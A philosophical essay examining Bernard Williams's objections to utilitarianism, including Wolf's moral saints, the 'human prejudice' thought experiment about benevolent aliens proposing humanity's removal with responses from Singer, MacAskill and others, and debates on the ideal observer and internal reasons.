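Suppose a hundred people live on an island and each of them wants only the greatest total welfare. On a preference theory, how well they do depends on how far this wish comes true. A simple way to represent this is to let each islander's welfare equal the average welfare on the island, $\bar{w}$:

$$w_i = \bar{w} \quad \text{for every islander } i.$$

If everyone's welfare is 0, the average is 0 and the equation holds, but it also holds if everyone's welfare is 10 or 90. The islanders agree with each other completely, but they have no reason to do anything. Even a famine or a good harvest would make no difference, because they care about food only if it affects welfare, and on this theory it affects welfare only if somebody cares about it.

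Then a farmer arrives who wants rain for his beans. If there are now $n$ people and the farmer's welfare is $w_F$,

$$\bar{w} = \frac{(n-1)\bar{w} + w_F}{n}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \bar{w} = w_F.$$

Everyone's welfare now depends on the farmer's. If rain raises his welfare from 20 to 60, it does the same for each of the hundred maximisers, and the total rises by 4,040 instead of 40. One person with an ordinary wish is enough to give everyone on the island a purpose.

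Preference utilitarians can avoid this multiplication by refusing to count desires about other people's welfare. Williams thought this would make their theory hopelessly shallow. It would exclude a hatred of cruelty, or George's opposition to chemical weapons, and leave nothing between selfish wants and impersonal benevolence. A narrower rule could exclude only the desire for a high total and still count George's commitment. But the original hundred islanders would then have no desires that counted, as under Overvold's restriction, and would still have nothing to work on until the farmer came.

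A hedonist can deny that good outcomes depend on projects at all, because people who want only the general good still get toothache and enjoy the sun. Williams conceded in a parenthesis that good outcomes consist only "in part" of successful projects, since some agreeable experiences don't satisfy anyone's project. If hedonism is true, the islanders' aim isn't vacuous, because they can treat one another's teeth and build a bathhouse.

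Williams had another argument that does apply to hedonists. He thought that happiness requires being involved in, or at least content with, something else, so people who pursue nothing but happiness are unlikely to find it. He allowed that someone can make a project of pursuing pleasure, but thought such a life was hard to define and hard to live. He remarked that among the very rich it often involves a good deal of ritual, apparently to keep boredom away. This is a claim about human psychology, much weaker than the charge of vacuity. A warm bath is pleasant whatever else one wants. But chess is dull if neither player minds losing, and a great deal of human happiness probably also depends on caring about something else.

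If so, the islanders have good reason to change. Suppose each gets 20 units of welfare from baths and sunshine, but would get 50 from a life that also included chess, marriages and quarrels about fences. As impartial maximisers, they should acquire these attachments, with a drug if necessary, because the total would rise from 2,000 to 5,000. The doctor's situation is different because there is so much preventable misery around her. Learning to love the violin might bring her 30 units, but if the time she gave to it would otherwise have brought the children in her programme 1,000, she should stay as she is.

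### Moral saints

Even if the doctor should stay as she is, other people may not want to be like her. In *Moral Saints*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) thought they had good reason not to. She defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and she described two kinds. The Loving Saint is happy when other people are happy and gladly gives up his own pleasures. The Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else but denies himself for the sake of morality. The doctor is more or less a Loving Saint. Her brother would become a Rational Saint if he went to the clinic and missed his daughter for the rest of his life. Williams's objection applies to the brother but hardly to the doctor, whereas Wolf criticised both kinds of saint.

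A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. He will find it hard to justify gourmet cooking when the same resources could do more good elsewhere. Sarcastic wit is also awkward for him, because it depends on some resignation about people's faults, and he has to look for the best in people.

An Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal, but she may decide that she loves swimming enough to make the sacrifice. Wolf thought that the desire to be as good as possible absorbs or demotes a person's other desires rather than competing with them, so that saints seem either to lack a personal self or to deny it. When the Loving Saint gives up a fishing trip without regret, Wolf suspected that he had never really loved fishing.

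As Wolf recognised, a utilitarian saint needn't be so dreary. A saint who works as a doctor could do a little gardening, since her own happiness counts and rest may keep her from breaking down and so make her more useful. But she would have to be willing to stop as soon as the time would do more good elsewhere, and she would value her roses as a contribution to the general happiness. Someone who loves roses for their beauty might refuse to exchange them for a pastime that produced more happiness. Railton's Juan could love roses for their beauty, but only because he doesn't keep checking whether something else would do more good.

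Some philosophers think Wolf was unfair to saints. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, objected that real ones aren't bland. St Francis is easier to think of as eccentric than as lacking individuality, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice. Adams thought an exceptional capacity for joy was more typical of saints than melancholy. *Hip to Be Square*, a later defence of moral saints, argues that they are more complex than Wolf's definition allows. These are good reasons to doubt that total devotion makes people dull. They help less in the doctor's case, because St Francis wasn't trying to maximise a sum of welfare, and devotion to God or to truth may leave room for oddities that a calculation would remove.

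Utilitarians have a blunter reply, and Wolf supplied most of it herself. She thought a world full of moral saints would probably contain less happiness than one where people pursued a variety of ideals, so utilitarians shouldn't want everyone to be a saint. But this doesn't excuse an individual utilitarian from being one, because the happiness she and her neighbours would gain if she led a richer life is "pathetically small" compared with the good she could do for the sick and the starving. The world needn't go without oboe players either, since some of the children the doctor vaccinates may take up the oboe.

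Wolf also thought that it can be good for a person to be witty or to play well, apart from the happiness this brings. She called this the point of view of individual perfection, and held that it gives people reasons that are neither moral nor selfish. She thought some of us would have reason to be sorry if our children grew up to be moral saints. Utilitarians who believe that welfare is the source of all reasons must disagree. Those who take utilitarianism to be only a theory of morality can accept that the doctor is morally better than her brother and still hope that their children turn out like him.

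### The person or the aim

Wolf cited Williams as one of the critics who find flaws in the perfect utilitarian and conclude that something is wrong with utilitarianism. She rejected this inference because the flaws of a person who follows a moral theory perfectly may not be flaws in the theory, and may show only that it isn't always better to be morally better.

The cases of the doctor and the machine support Wolf on this point. Either can have the general good as its only aim without being alienated from what it does, and the aim isn't empty as long as somebody has other projects or, if hedonism is true, can feel pleasure and pain. It would probably be a mistake for *everyone* to have only this aim, but utilitarians can agree, because the reason is that total welfare would be lower.

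Williams's objection is much stronger as a reason not to ask such devotion of people who have other attachments. The doctor's peace of mind doesn't answer it. If the violin maker took a drug that left him caring only about total welfare, he could then leave his daughter without distress and keep his integrity. But he still loves her when he decides whether to take it, and he would be giving up what Williams thought it could be unreasonable to give up. An agent that has never cared about anything but the general good doesn't have to make that choice.

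None of this shows that the doctor has the right aim. A torturer can be just as wholehearted. And if the doctor's aim is a mistake, she has no other commitments that might make her hesitate.

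## Aliens who would improve the world by removing us

The doctor who makes way for a better administrator gives up her post and perhaps her life. Now suppose that wise aliens work out that total welfare would be higher without human beings, and ask her to help get rid of humanity. Far more would be lost than her own life, but if she believed the aliens, she would still have to help them.

The case comes from the end of Williams's posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). The "human prejudice" is his ironic name for the special concern people have for human beings just because they are human. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we do everything we can to get them out, without first asking what they are like. Critics call this concern speciesism and compare it with racism. Williams thought it could rest on humans mattering more to *us*, without any belief that they matter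 most in the universe. No other species on Earth can argue with us about it, so he turned to science fiction to imagine one that could.

### What the visitors want

If the aliens just want to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, defending ourselves raises no great moral difficulty. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals must grant more intelligent visitors a right to eat people. Williams thought that if such visitors turned up, only a madman would stop to discuss their rights.

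Williams's example of aliens whose faces seem to be full of worms is harder to deal with. They are kind and want only to live in close company with us. A utilitarian can count our disgust as a loss of welfare and weigh it against the benefits of their company. But Williams added that they might also want, peacefully, to make the rest of the world more disgusting.

He then imagined aliens who are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much pride in one's species, or too much cultural independence, leads to destruction. So, without killing anyone, they will painlessly remove our prejudices and any cultural peculiarities that get in the way. This resembles the drug that changed the doctor's aims, except that everyone has to take it. If the aliens regard special concern for one's own children as a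 prejudice, the violin maker will stop caring more about his daughter than about other people's. The doctor herself would lose little, since an impartial maximiser has no such attachments.

In Williams's last version, the aliens are still benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted, but they have concluded that our prejudices cannot be reformed and that nothing in this part of the universe will get better until we are gone.

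The economist Tyler Cowen described a third possibility in his interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023). His aliens suffer less stress and depression than we do, and they would be happier on Earth than we are. He doesn't assume that they are wise or that they have weighed our interests.

An impartial maximiser may see no difference between removing people because they do harm and removing them because somebody else would be happier in their place. Suppose that each of the eight billion people alive has 30 units of welfare ahead, or 240 billion in all (the numbers are invented and leave out later generations). In Williams's version, humans would go on to do 340 billion units of harm to other beings. In Cowen's, they harm nobody, but the aliens would enjoy 340 billion units on Earth that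 they couldn't get anywhere else. Either way, total welfare is 100 billion units higher if humans are removed. Most people would see a large difference between the two cases, as they would between evicting a tenant who is poisoning the neighbours and evicting one because somebody else would enjoy the flat more.

### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expected the aliens' proposals to divide humanity into collaborators and resisters, and he thought the utilitarians would probably collaborate. To win over other people, the collaborators need arguments that humans can follow. They can use arguments that the aliens accept too, just as someone who wants the Basques to assimilate needn't argue from Basque culture. This should suit universalists, who think the correct moral principles are ones that any rational being could share.

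Shared principles needn't favour the collaborators. The two species might be too different to live together, so the best plan could be a non-aggression pact and keeping well apart. But if they must live together, the principles are not guaranteed to protect or even allow human peculiarities. The aliens may know from long experience that tolerating such peculiarities leads to injustice. Williams granted that on these assumptions the collaborators are right and we should let the aliens reshape us.

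Williams then asked what would stop a universalist from going further. A universalist who has let the aliens decide which human attachments may survive will find it awkward to reject their judgement that humans shouldn't survive either. He may feel that this is quite different, but he has already agreed to distrust feelings of that kind, and the aliens can tell him that this one is also a self-serving prejudice. *The Human Prejudice* claims only that universalists might agree to our removal if benevolent aliens wanted it, and that those who hesitated couldn't be sure they weren't just prejudiced. The only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" The paper doesn't claim that benevolent aliens would want to remove us, or that universalists would have to agree if they did.

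This argument is powerful against total utilitarians but weaker against other universalists, who may hold that nobody should kill innocents of any species to raise total welfare. The aliens might well agree. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) argues that truly moral visitors would settle on something like the "prime directive" of science fiction, which forbids explorers to interfere with less developed civilisations. A universalist who relies on such a principle can also check whether it is self-serving by imagining human explorers who find a quarrelsome species and calculate that its neighbours would be better off without it. If he would forbid the explorers to wipe it out, he can forbid the aliens to wipe us out for the same reason. He still can't be sure that he is free of prejudice, but hardly anyone could be sure of that about any moral belief.

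Scheffler's prerogative, which lets people give their own interests extra weight up to a limit, would justify only weak resistance. With a multiplier of 5, a woman who stands to lose 30 units may refuse, as in the lifeboat, unless others would gain more than 150. If the gain from removing humanity divides evenly, her own removal is worth 42.5 units to others, so she may hide in the hills. But she may not blow up the alien fleet, because if she holds back, she loses 30 units while everyone else together gains just over 100 billion. She could say that she is acting for eight billion people, each of whom has the same permission to refuse. But the prerogative lets people favour their *own* interests, and it isn't clear that they can use it on each other's behalf. If they can't, people may hide but may not defend anyone else, and their resistance would not last long.

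Williams thought the resisters already had something better, which he called "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species". He compared them to a people defending its culture against another that wants to dominate or absorb it. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" isn't, and Basque separatists appeal to it. Resisters who tell each other to stand up for human beings are making an ethical appeal in the same way. Williams believed that we rely on this loyalty all the time, as when we rush to the burning building, but never have to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to *its* species.

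Williams also admitted that people have used coercive rhetoric, lied about how different other groups are, and killed in the name of group loyalty. He granted that opponents of speciesism often have a point about how we treat animals, even though he rejected their reasons. And he noticed that many critically minded people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but distrust it in dominant ones. By that standard, the arrival of much more powerful aliens would make species loyalty more acceptable, since humans would no longer be the dominant group.

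### Joining the aliens

Singer, a utilitarian and the best-known critic of speciesism, replied to Williams in 2009, and Grau (2016) quotes the reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Singer thought the courageous course was to ignore the instinct to back one's tribe, country, race or species, right or wrong, and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it fanciful that a fair-minded, well-informed and farsighted judge could ever see no alternative to removing our species, but if that were so, he thought we should give the same answer. Grau defends Williams but admires Singer for being so straightforward.

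In the 2023 interview, Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He then added conditions that Cowen hadn't set. The aliens would have to be wiser than we are, know how to make the world better for everyone, and give human interests full weight. If they still concluded that we had to be removed, and their calculations were right, he would side with them.

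Cowen objected that Singer was making the aliens nicer than he had described them. They might be happier and better able to succeed on Earth without being wise, and Cowen would still side with the humans. Singer said he would not. He thought Cowen had now described a case in which what was good for the aliens also produced the most happiness overall.

That doesn't follow merely from the aliens being happier than we are. Suppose eight billion people have 30 units of welfare each, and five billion aliens would have 40 each in their place. The aliens would be happier, but their total would be 200 billion units, against 240 billion for the humans. A total utilitarian should then fight for the humans. Singer may have assumed that the aliens' total would be higher because Cowen had also said they would do better with the planet than we would.

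According to Conversations with Tyler, Singer then accepted that he owed his species no loyalty above the general good. He said that one can support a football team without thinking it deserves to win, but that here everything is at stake. When Cowen asked what he would do if there were no common scale for comparing human and alien happiness, he said he wouldn't know. He also denied that human extinction would be less of a loss if intelligent aliens existed too far away for us ever to meet them. On his view, aliens make humans dispensable only if they would make better use of our place.

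William MacAskill is a philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2022 he told Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that he saw no particular reason to expect a civilisation descended from humans to be much more valuable than an alien one, and called it "a toss-up". Cowen said he would bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans, and asked him whether there was really a 50% chance that he would fight for the aliens.

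MacAskill replied that he gives some weight to two moral views, one on which aliens are as likely as humans to build a great civilisation and one that is partial to humans. He would therefore favour the humans to some extent, but he thought it would be a mistake to favour them by 10,000 to 1. Such a bias might lead us, for example, to take a gamble that MacAskill would refuse, with a 50% chance of saving the humans and a 50% chance of wiping out both sides.

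Some invented numbers show when his refusal makes sense. Suppose humans are about to lose a war, and the alien civilisation that replaces them will be worth 100. A desperate weapon would either save the humans and destroy the aliens, or destroy both. If a human civilisation counts for $k$ times as much as an equally good alien one, using the weapon is worth $50k$ and surrendering is worth 100, so the humans should use it only if $k$ is above 2. Give the impartial view a weight of 80%, and give 20% to a view on which humans count three times as much. Then

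$$k = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4,$$

and MacAskill is right to refuse. But if humans counted 10,000 times as much on the partial view, the same 20% would make $k$ about 2,001, and he should use the weapon. Giving weight to both views therefore leads to a moderate answer only if the partial view is fairly moderate already.

If the two civilisations were equally valuable, an impartial maximiser would want victory for whichever side could end the war with less suffering.

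The bioethicist Julian Savulescu discussed Williams's aliens in a 2010 chapter on what we would owe to superior beings. Grau quotes his conclusion that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. But Savulescu also thought humans could justifiably resist beings who tried to kill them to improve the world. He argued that self-interest gives us reasons independent of morality, so a man may have a moral duty to die for his country and still have most reason to desert.

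Grau objects that Savulescu does not answer Williams's question, which was whether universalists can justify resistance by their own moral principles. Savulescu instead justifies it by setting morality aside. Grau also objects that Savulescu says little about the aliens who would reshape us, and treats their plan as removing only speciesism, when they would also remove other things that made a culture too independent.

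Grau is right that Savulescu leaves Williams's challenge to universalists unanswered. Still, "Which side are you on?" is a question about what to choose, and self-interest is relevant to that choice. Singer could have said something similar. A New York Review of Books review of the volume containing his reply to Williams describes him as having come to think, with some ambivalence, that a moral principle can establish what morality requires without giving us a decisive reason to do it. On that view, it could be right to join the aliens and yet not irrational to fight them.

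Self-interest is an unreliable basis for resisting the aliens. A woman with a week to live has almost nothing to gain for herself by resisting, although she may care a great deal about what happens to her grandchildren. And if the aliens offered a comfortable retirement to anyone who helped them, self-interest would favour betraying the rest of humanity.

### Whether to believe the visitors

Readers who recoil from Singer's answer may be rejecting total utilitarianism, or they may just not believe the aliens. The doctor would have the same doubt. Suppose the aliens say that humans will do 340 billion units of harm, and she thinks they are either right or completely wrong. If they are right, removing humanity raises total welfare by 100 billion units. If humans would have harmed nobody, removing them lowers it by 240 billion. She should help only if she is more than about 71% confident that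 the aliens are right.

Even at 80% confidence, she has reason to gather evidence first, as she did with the administrator. Helping at once has an expected gain of 32 billion units, compared with 80 billion if she could find out for certain first. She should therefore make the aliens prove their case unless the delay would lose more than 48 billion units. Extinction is permanent, so she couldn't correct a mistake later.

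The aliens would find it hard to prove that removing us would improve the world. Crossing space shows that they are good at engineering, but not that they can compare human happiness with their own or predict what humans will do over the coming centuries. Cowen's aliens would also get the planet. Like the minister who organises a strike and presents it to the doctor as news, they have a motive for telling her that she ought to go.

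The aliens would also have to explain why nothing gentler would work. If they can remove humanity, they can probably confine it to its own planet. Suppose this prevented all the harm and left humans with 200 billion of their 240 billion units. The total would be 200 billion higher than if the aliens removed them. Singer saw this problem when he wrote that the judge would have to find no alternative. In the 2023 interview, he also said that people who can't be sure of their calculations should sometimes follow generally accepted rules, and that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had been too confident that he could get things right. Someone who takes this advice should be very reluctant to help aliens exterminate eight billion people, whatever he says about an imaginary case in which the aliens are certainly right.

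Cowen seems to have wanted to test whether utilitarians mean what they say. Some of them would probably fail. Singer admits that he gives away less than he thinks he should, according to The New York Review of Books. The temptation to stay alive is much stronger than the temptation to keep some of one's income. But even if MacAskill did fight for the humans, as Cowen predicted, that wouldn't show that it was right to fight for them, or that someone who cared only about total welfare would have done so.

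To test total utilitarianism itself, we have to assume that the aliens are right and that every gentler plan has failed. Many people would still side with the humans, as Cowen does, and this counts against the theory. It is hard to say how much, because nobody has ever been certain of anything like this, and readers who try to imagine being certain may still doubt the aliens. Cowen's version is more awkward for utilitarians because the humans in it have done nothing wrong. Most people already accept that a group that does terrible harm may have to be stopped, even if that greatly harms its members.

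Grau doubts that arguments will settle the matter. Some philosophers see Singer's willingness to join the aliens as a refutation of utilitarianism, while others see it as courage. Grau attributes this to a difference in sensibility between philosophers who are ready to revise ordinary morality when a theory requires it and those who trust moral theory less. He admits that explaining the disagreement this way places him in the second group, and that the first group will probably think its opponents have made a mistake.

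### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Singer included both race and species among the loyalties we should resist. Williams thought they differed in two ways. First, racists who have to justify themselves cite supposed facts about intelligence or character, which are false and help to keep one group in power. People who rescue someone because "it's a human being" don't usually look for a further fact to support this. Second, members of different races can argue with each other. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but with animals, according to *The Human Prejudice*, that is the only question there could be.

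The second difference disappears when the aliens land, because they *can* argue with us. Williams said that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. So loyalty to our species looks more like loyalty to a race in the alien scenario than it does now. Williams could rightly answer that the Basques and their neighbours can argue with each other too, and that this doesn't make loyalty to a culture racist. But he then needs another way to tell acceptable group loyalties from unacceptable ones.

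Savulescu attacked the first difference, arguing that a racist could favour his own race without offering reasons, and that people who favour humans could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replied that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it might have been otherwise. But racism is deep-seated in many people too. Williams accepted that the human prejudice could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

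Savulescu also thought that species membership was too arbitrary to matter, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined us discovering that half the people in the world are made of silicon instead of carbon, and thought we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but concludes that the biologist's definition of "human" was never the one we cared about, since we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads her as making a similar point.

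This answers the charge that species loyalty is arbitrary, but it also makes the boundary of that loyalty less definite. If "human" can include silicon people because we have lived with them all our lives, it might come to include aliens who had lived among us for long enough. Loyalty to humanity would then be partly loyalty to those who share our way of life. That is easier to defend than loyalty to a set of chromosomes, but it would give people less reason to resist aliens who already lived among them.

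*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, suggests that even the burning building example doesn't show that we care about human beings as such, on the grounds that we wouldn't make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state. But firefighters probably would carry such a patient out, though they might save a conscious person first. A stronger objection in the notes is that partiality to humans departs from equal treatment, so it's unclear why it shouldn't need a justification.

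In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider when loyalty to a group can justify partiality. They imagine that you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or one person drowning on the other. If the one person is your brother, you may plausibly save him. If he is a stranger of your own race, that is no excuse for letting the two drown. They conclude that group loyalty can justify partiality only if the attachment behind it is valuable in some way.

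One candidate comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid of Giza. If we could build a finer pyramid only by demolishing the old one, we would have a reason to keep the old one. A family may also keep a worn-out dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought that both kinds of reason applied to humanity, because human beings are valuable creatures that already exist and because we are human ourselves.

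A fair-minded alien with no loyalty to humans could share the first reason, and might hesitate to replace us with happier beings much as we would hesitate to demolish the pyramid. Only humans can have the second reason. Cohen conceded that enough extra value could outweigh either, though he thought we should still mourn the loss. His critics suspect that he was only describing status quo bias. A strict total utilitarian has to reject both reasons, except where losing something lowers welfare.

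Loyalty to humanity is better supported than loyalty to a race, because it needn't depend on lies about other beings and can draw on a shared way of life that people have reason to value. But it doesn't justify everything done in its name. Someone may save his brother before two strangers, but he may not push two strangers off the pier to make room for him. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could permit people to refuse the aliens' request and defend themselves, without permitting them to use a weapon that is as likely to destroy both civilisations as to save their own.

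## Whether there is an impartial standpoint to defer to

A woman who resists the aliens out of loyalty to humanity relies on something the aliens don't share. The doctor who would help them can seem to have a better authority on her side, since many people suppose that the general good makes a claim on everyone, including those who don't care about it. Sidgwick wrote of the point of view of the universe, adding "if I may say so", but Williams rejected the phrase because he thought the universe has no point of view.

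### Importance to the universe

Something has *absolute importance* if it matters to the universe, and not just to somebody who lives in it. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams noted that nearly all Renaissance thinkers believed human beings had this importance. Writers in the tradition of the Italian poet Petrarch celebrated human excellence. Martin Luther thought people were wretched and fallen, but also that their fall mattered centrally to God. Williams suspected that even Bertrand Russell, who lamented how brief human life is and how tiny the Earth, was still rating humans on a cosmic scale, only very low. He thought this confused failing a test with there being no test, in which case human life would be neither important nor *insignificant* to the universe.

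Williams could base concern for humans on their mattering more to *us*, but he thought his critics had to appeal to absolute importance. Singer holds that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because persons are self-aware and rational, and that we should check whether each individual has these characteristics instead of asking about its species. Williams asked why these characteristics should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we esteem rationality, then being human can count too, because we also care about human beings. If they count because the world is better for containing rational creatures, we are imagining that our own best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe", though insects, in all their variety, are at least as spectacular.

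Williams acknowledged that Singer has another answer. As a utilitarian, Singer gives persons special attention only because they can suffer in special ways. Savulescu adds, in a passage that Grau quotes, that one can believe suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order. This seems right as far as it goes. A child's pain is bad for the child whatever the universe is like, and it is no less bad for her when a stranger considers it.

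Williams wasn't sceptical about objectivity in general. He wrote about an "absolute conception" of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a representation of the world as it is anyway. Such a representation could include the fact that the child is in pain and wants it to stop. But the doctor needs more than this, because the fact that each pain is bad for the creature that has it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to maximise total welfare. When he introduced his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Williams said his opponents were trying to project human attitudes onto the universe. He would have called concern for total welfare one of those attitudes.

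That doesn't make the attitude a bad one. According to Grau, Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, and would only point out that these values have no firmer foundation than other people's loyalty to humans. The doctor can accept this and reply that their loyalty has no firmer foundation than her devotion to total welfare.

### The ideal observer

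Many utilitarians, including Singer, have used an imagined judge, the ideal observer, to explain what impartiality requires. He knows everything and cares equally about everyone affected, and the better of two outcomes is the one he would prefer. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described his version as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". Utilitarians often make the observer benevolent too.

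Utilitarians use the ideal observer to correct a fault in our sympathies. We already think suffering is bad, but we mind it less the further away it is, whether in miles, kinship, nationality or species. Williams compared this to an inverse square law, by which someone three times as distant would get a ninth of the concern. The ideal observer takes on all suffering equally, and utilitarians hope we can make our own compassion consistent by trying to see things as he does.

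Williams's first objection was that the observer only observes, so even if he knows which outcome would be best, it doesn't follow that each of us should try to bring it about. Much of the suffering he sees is caused by animals eating other animals. Utilitarians usually say that we have better uses for our time than policing nature, but Williams thought this was a feeble rationalisation of a sounder reaction, which is that the whole idea is crazy. But Grau quotes the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, who is inclined to think that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species. An impartial maximiser would agree if their extinction raised total welfare.

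The second objection goes deeper. In outline, it runs:

1. The ideal observer corrects our bias only if we think of everyone's suffering as being as vivid, and as closely connected with our reasons for acting, as our own.
2. Taking on every creature's suffering in this way, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare.
3. Anyone who really acted on that experience would "annihilate the planet" if he could, and any other planet with similar suffering.
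4. So the observer's experience can't tell us how to act better.

If this is right, a doctor who truly shared the observer's experience would try to kill everyone, herself included, rather than hand over her vaccination programme to a better administrator.

Singer and Savulescu replied that the argument works only against negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering and give happiness no weight. Suppose the lives on a planet contain 600 units of happiness and 400 of suffering. An observer who counts only suffering scores the planet at minus 400 and an empty planet at zero, so he prefers the empty one. An observer who also counts happiness scores the inhabited planet at 200, so he wants life there to continue. Singer said that he had never been a negative utilitarian, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also considered pleasures and satisfactions to want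 the planet destroyed.

Grau doubts that Williams made such a simple mistake. Williams knew that some versions of the model counted other things besides suffering, and said he would concentrate on the simplest. Grau thinks Williams's point was about what it would be like to be the observer. He compares it to a story in which Fania Pascal told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Grau thinks utilitarians are similarly careless about their observer. They picture him calmly comparing totals, but if he resembled us at all, he would be so tormented that absorbing the world's pleasures as well would be little consolation.

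Grau also cites Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world where everyone was happy in the end if he had to found it on the torture of one small child. Alyosha says he wouldn't. But he could refuse to create such a world and still not want to destroy one in which a child had already been tortured. Grau accepts that these choices are importantly different, and uses the story only to show how hard it is to bear such suffering once we take it personally.

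### Whether the observer has to feel

Grau is probably right about how the observer would feel, but the feeling would be poor evidence about what ought to happen. If a woman of eighty had to feel every toothache, labour pain and bereavement of her life at once, she would beg for it to stop, and might even wish that she had never been born. Feeling all her pleasant afternoons at the same moment might not console her. Yet her life may have been well worth living, because she never had to bear all its pain at once.

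The world's suffering is likewise spread among billions of creatures, each of which feels only its own. The nightmare comes from imagining a single mind that feels all of it. A utilitarian who regards each person's welfare as a distinct good doesn't need to imagine such a mind.

So the ideal observer needs to know how bad each pain is for the creature that has it, but he needn't feel it himself. A nurse can judge that one patient's burn is worse than another's sprain without feeling either. She might judge poorly if she had never felt any pain, but she would judge worse if she felt all her patients' pain while deciding whom to treat.

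Grau could answer that the observer's torment shows that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If each unit of suffering counts double, the planet scores 600 minus 800, or minus 200, and the observer wants it gone. Someone might defend that weighting, but they would need better support for it than the reactions of a mind in unbearable pain.

Williams said that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our existence and our sanity. Savulescu objected that some animal rights activists seem to manage it, and that Singer at least tries. Grau replied that recognising a duty to care equally is very different from doing so. He is right, but the doctor only has to give equal *weight* to equal suffering. She can send the vaccine where it will do the most good while feeling far more for the children she has met.

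Utilitarians presented their observer as our own compassion without its biases, which seemed to explain why we should care what he prefers. An observer without feelings, who merely knows and weighs, isn't compassionate, so it's less clear why anyone should follow him. It's also unclear whether he would be a utilitarian. Grau notes that Williams had raised this doubt about dispassionate observers in an earlier book, *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*.

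Suppose one policy would give two people 90 and 10 units of welfare, while another would give them 45 each. The totals are 100 and 90. A total utilitarian must choose the first, but an observer could know everything, favour neither person, and still choose the second because it leaves the worse-off person with more. To make the observer choose the first, we have to build in the rule that he maximises the sum, so we can't then use his choice to show that the rule is correct.

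### Reasons to yield

Perhaps people have reasons to yield to the greater good, whatever any observer would feel. Whether they do depends partly on what a reason is. An *internal reason* is one a person could reach by sound deliberation from motives she already has. An *external reason* would apply to her even if no such deliberation could lead her to act on it. Williams thought all reasons for action were internal.

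Grau explains that Williams counted loyalties, projects, emotional tendencies and dispositions to judge things good or bad as motives, along with desires. People can also change their motives by deliberating, for instance by vividly imagining what a choice would mean for somebody else. A person can therefore have an internal reason to do something she doesn't currently want to do.

Suppose Anna runs the vaccination programme and doesn't want to give it up to the better administrator. But she cares about the children, and if she thought honestly about what her staying would mean for them, she would resign. On Williams's account, she already has a reason to resign. Now suppose Boris has the same job but cares only about his title and official car, and no fact or effort of imagination would change his mind. An externalist can say that the children's deaths give Boris a reason to resign anyway.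 Williams would deny this, just as he denied that the brutal husband had a reason to stop.

Savulescu finds Williams's view intolerable. He objects that it implies parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to, and that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we mind the pain. Grau replies that an indifferent parent may well be able to come to care by deliberating, and that Savulescu asserts the existence of external reasons without arguing for them. Grau's first reply works for Anna but not for Boris. Most people probably think that the children's deaths give Boris a reason to resign, and an externalist can explain what he is getting wrong, but the explanation won't make him resign.

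In an interview with Walker, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer put Kant, Sidgwick and Parfit among those who think that reasons for action are objective, and David Hume, J. L. Mackie and A. J. Ayer on the other side. According to Singer, Parfit held that if there are no objective truths about morality, we have no reasons for doing anything. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have defended what they call "impartial rationalism". Their *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016) discusses whether an evolutionary debunking argument threatens egoism more than it threatens universal benevolence.

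Evolution would probably have made us favour ourselves whether or not we had any special reason to, so our conviction that we have such a reason is weak evidence that we do. Evolution would have been less likely to produce a conviction that strangers on other continents matter equally, so perhaps we reached that one by reasoning. This argument weakens a rival to impartiality but doesn't show that impartiality is correct. It may also weaken the case for benevolence, which depends on our belief that our own pain is bad, because evolution can explain that belief too.

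Even if external reasons exist, they may not all be impartial. Grau points out that if an argument could show that parents have an external reason to care about their own children, it would probably resemble an argument that humans have an external reason to care about humanity. To prove that the violin maker must leave his daughter for the remote clinic, utilitarians would have to show that he has an external reason to promote total welfare and that no external reason to care for his daughter outweighs it.

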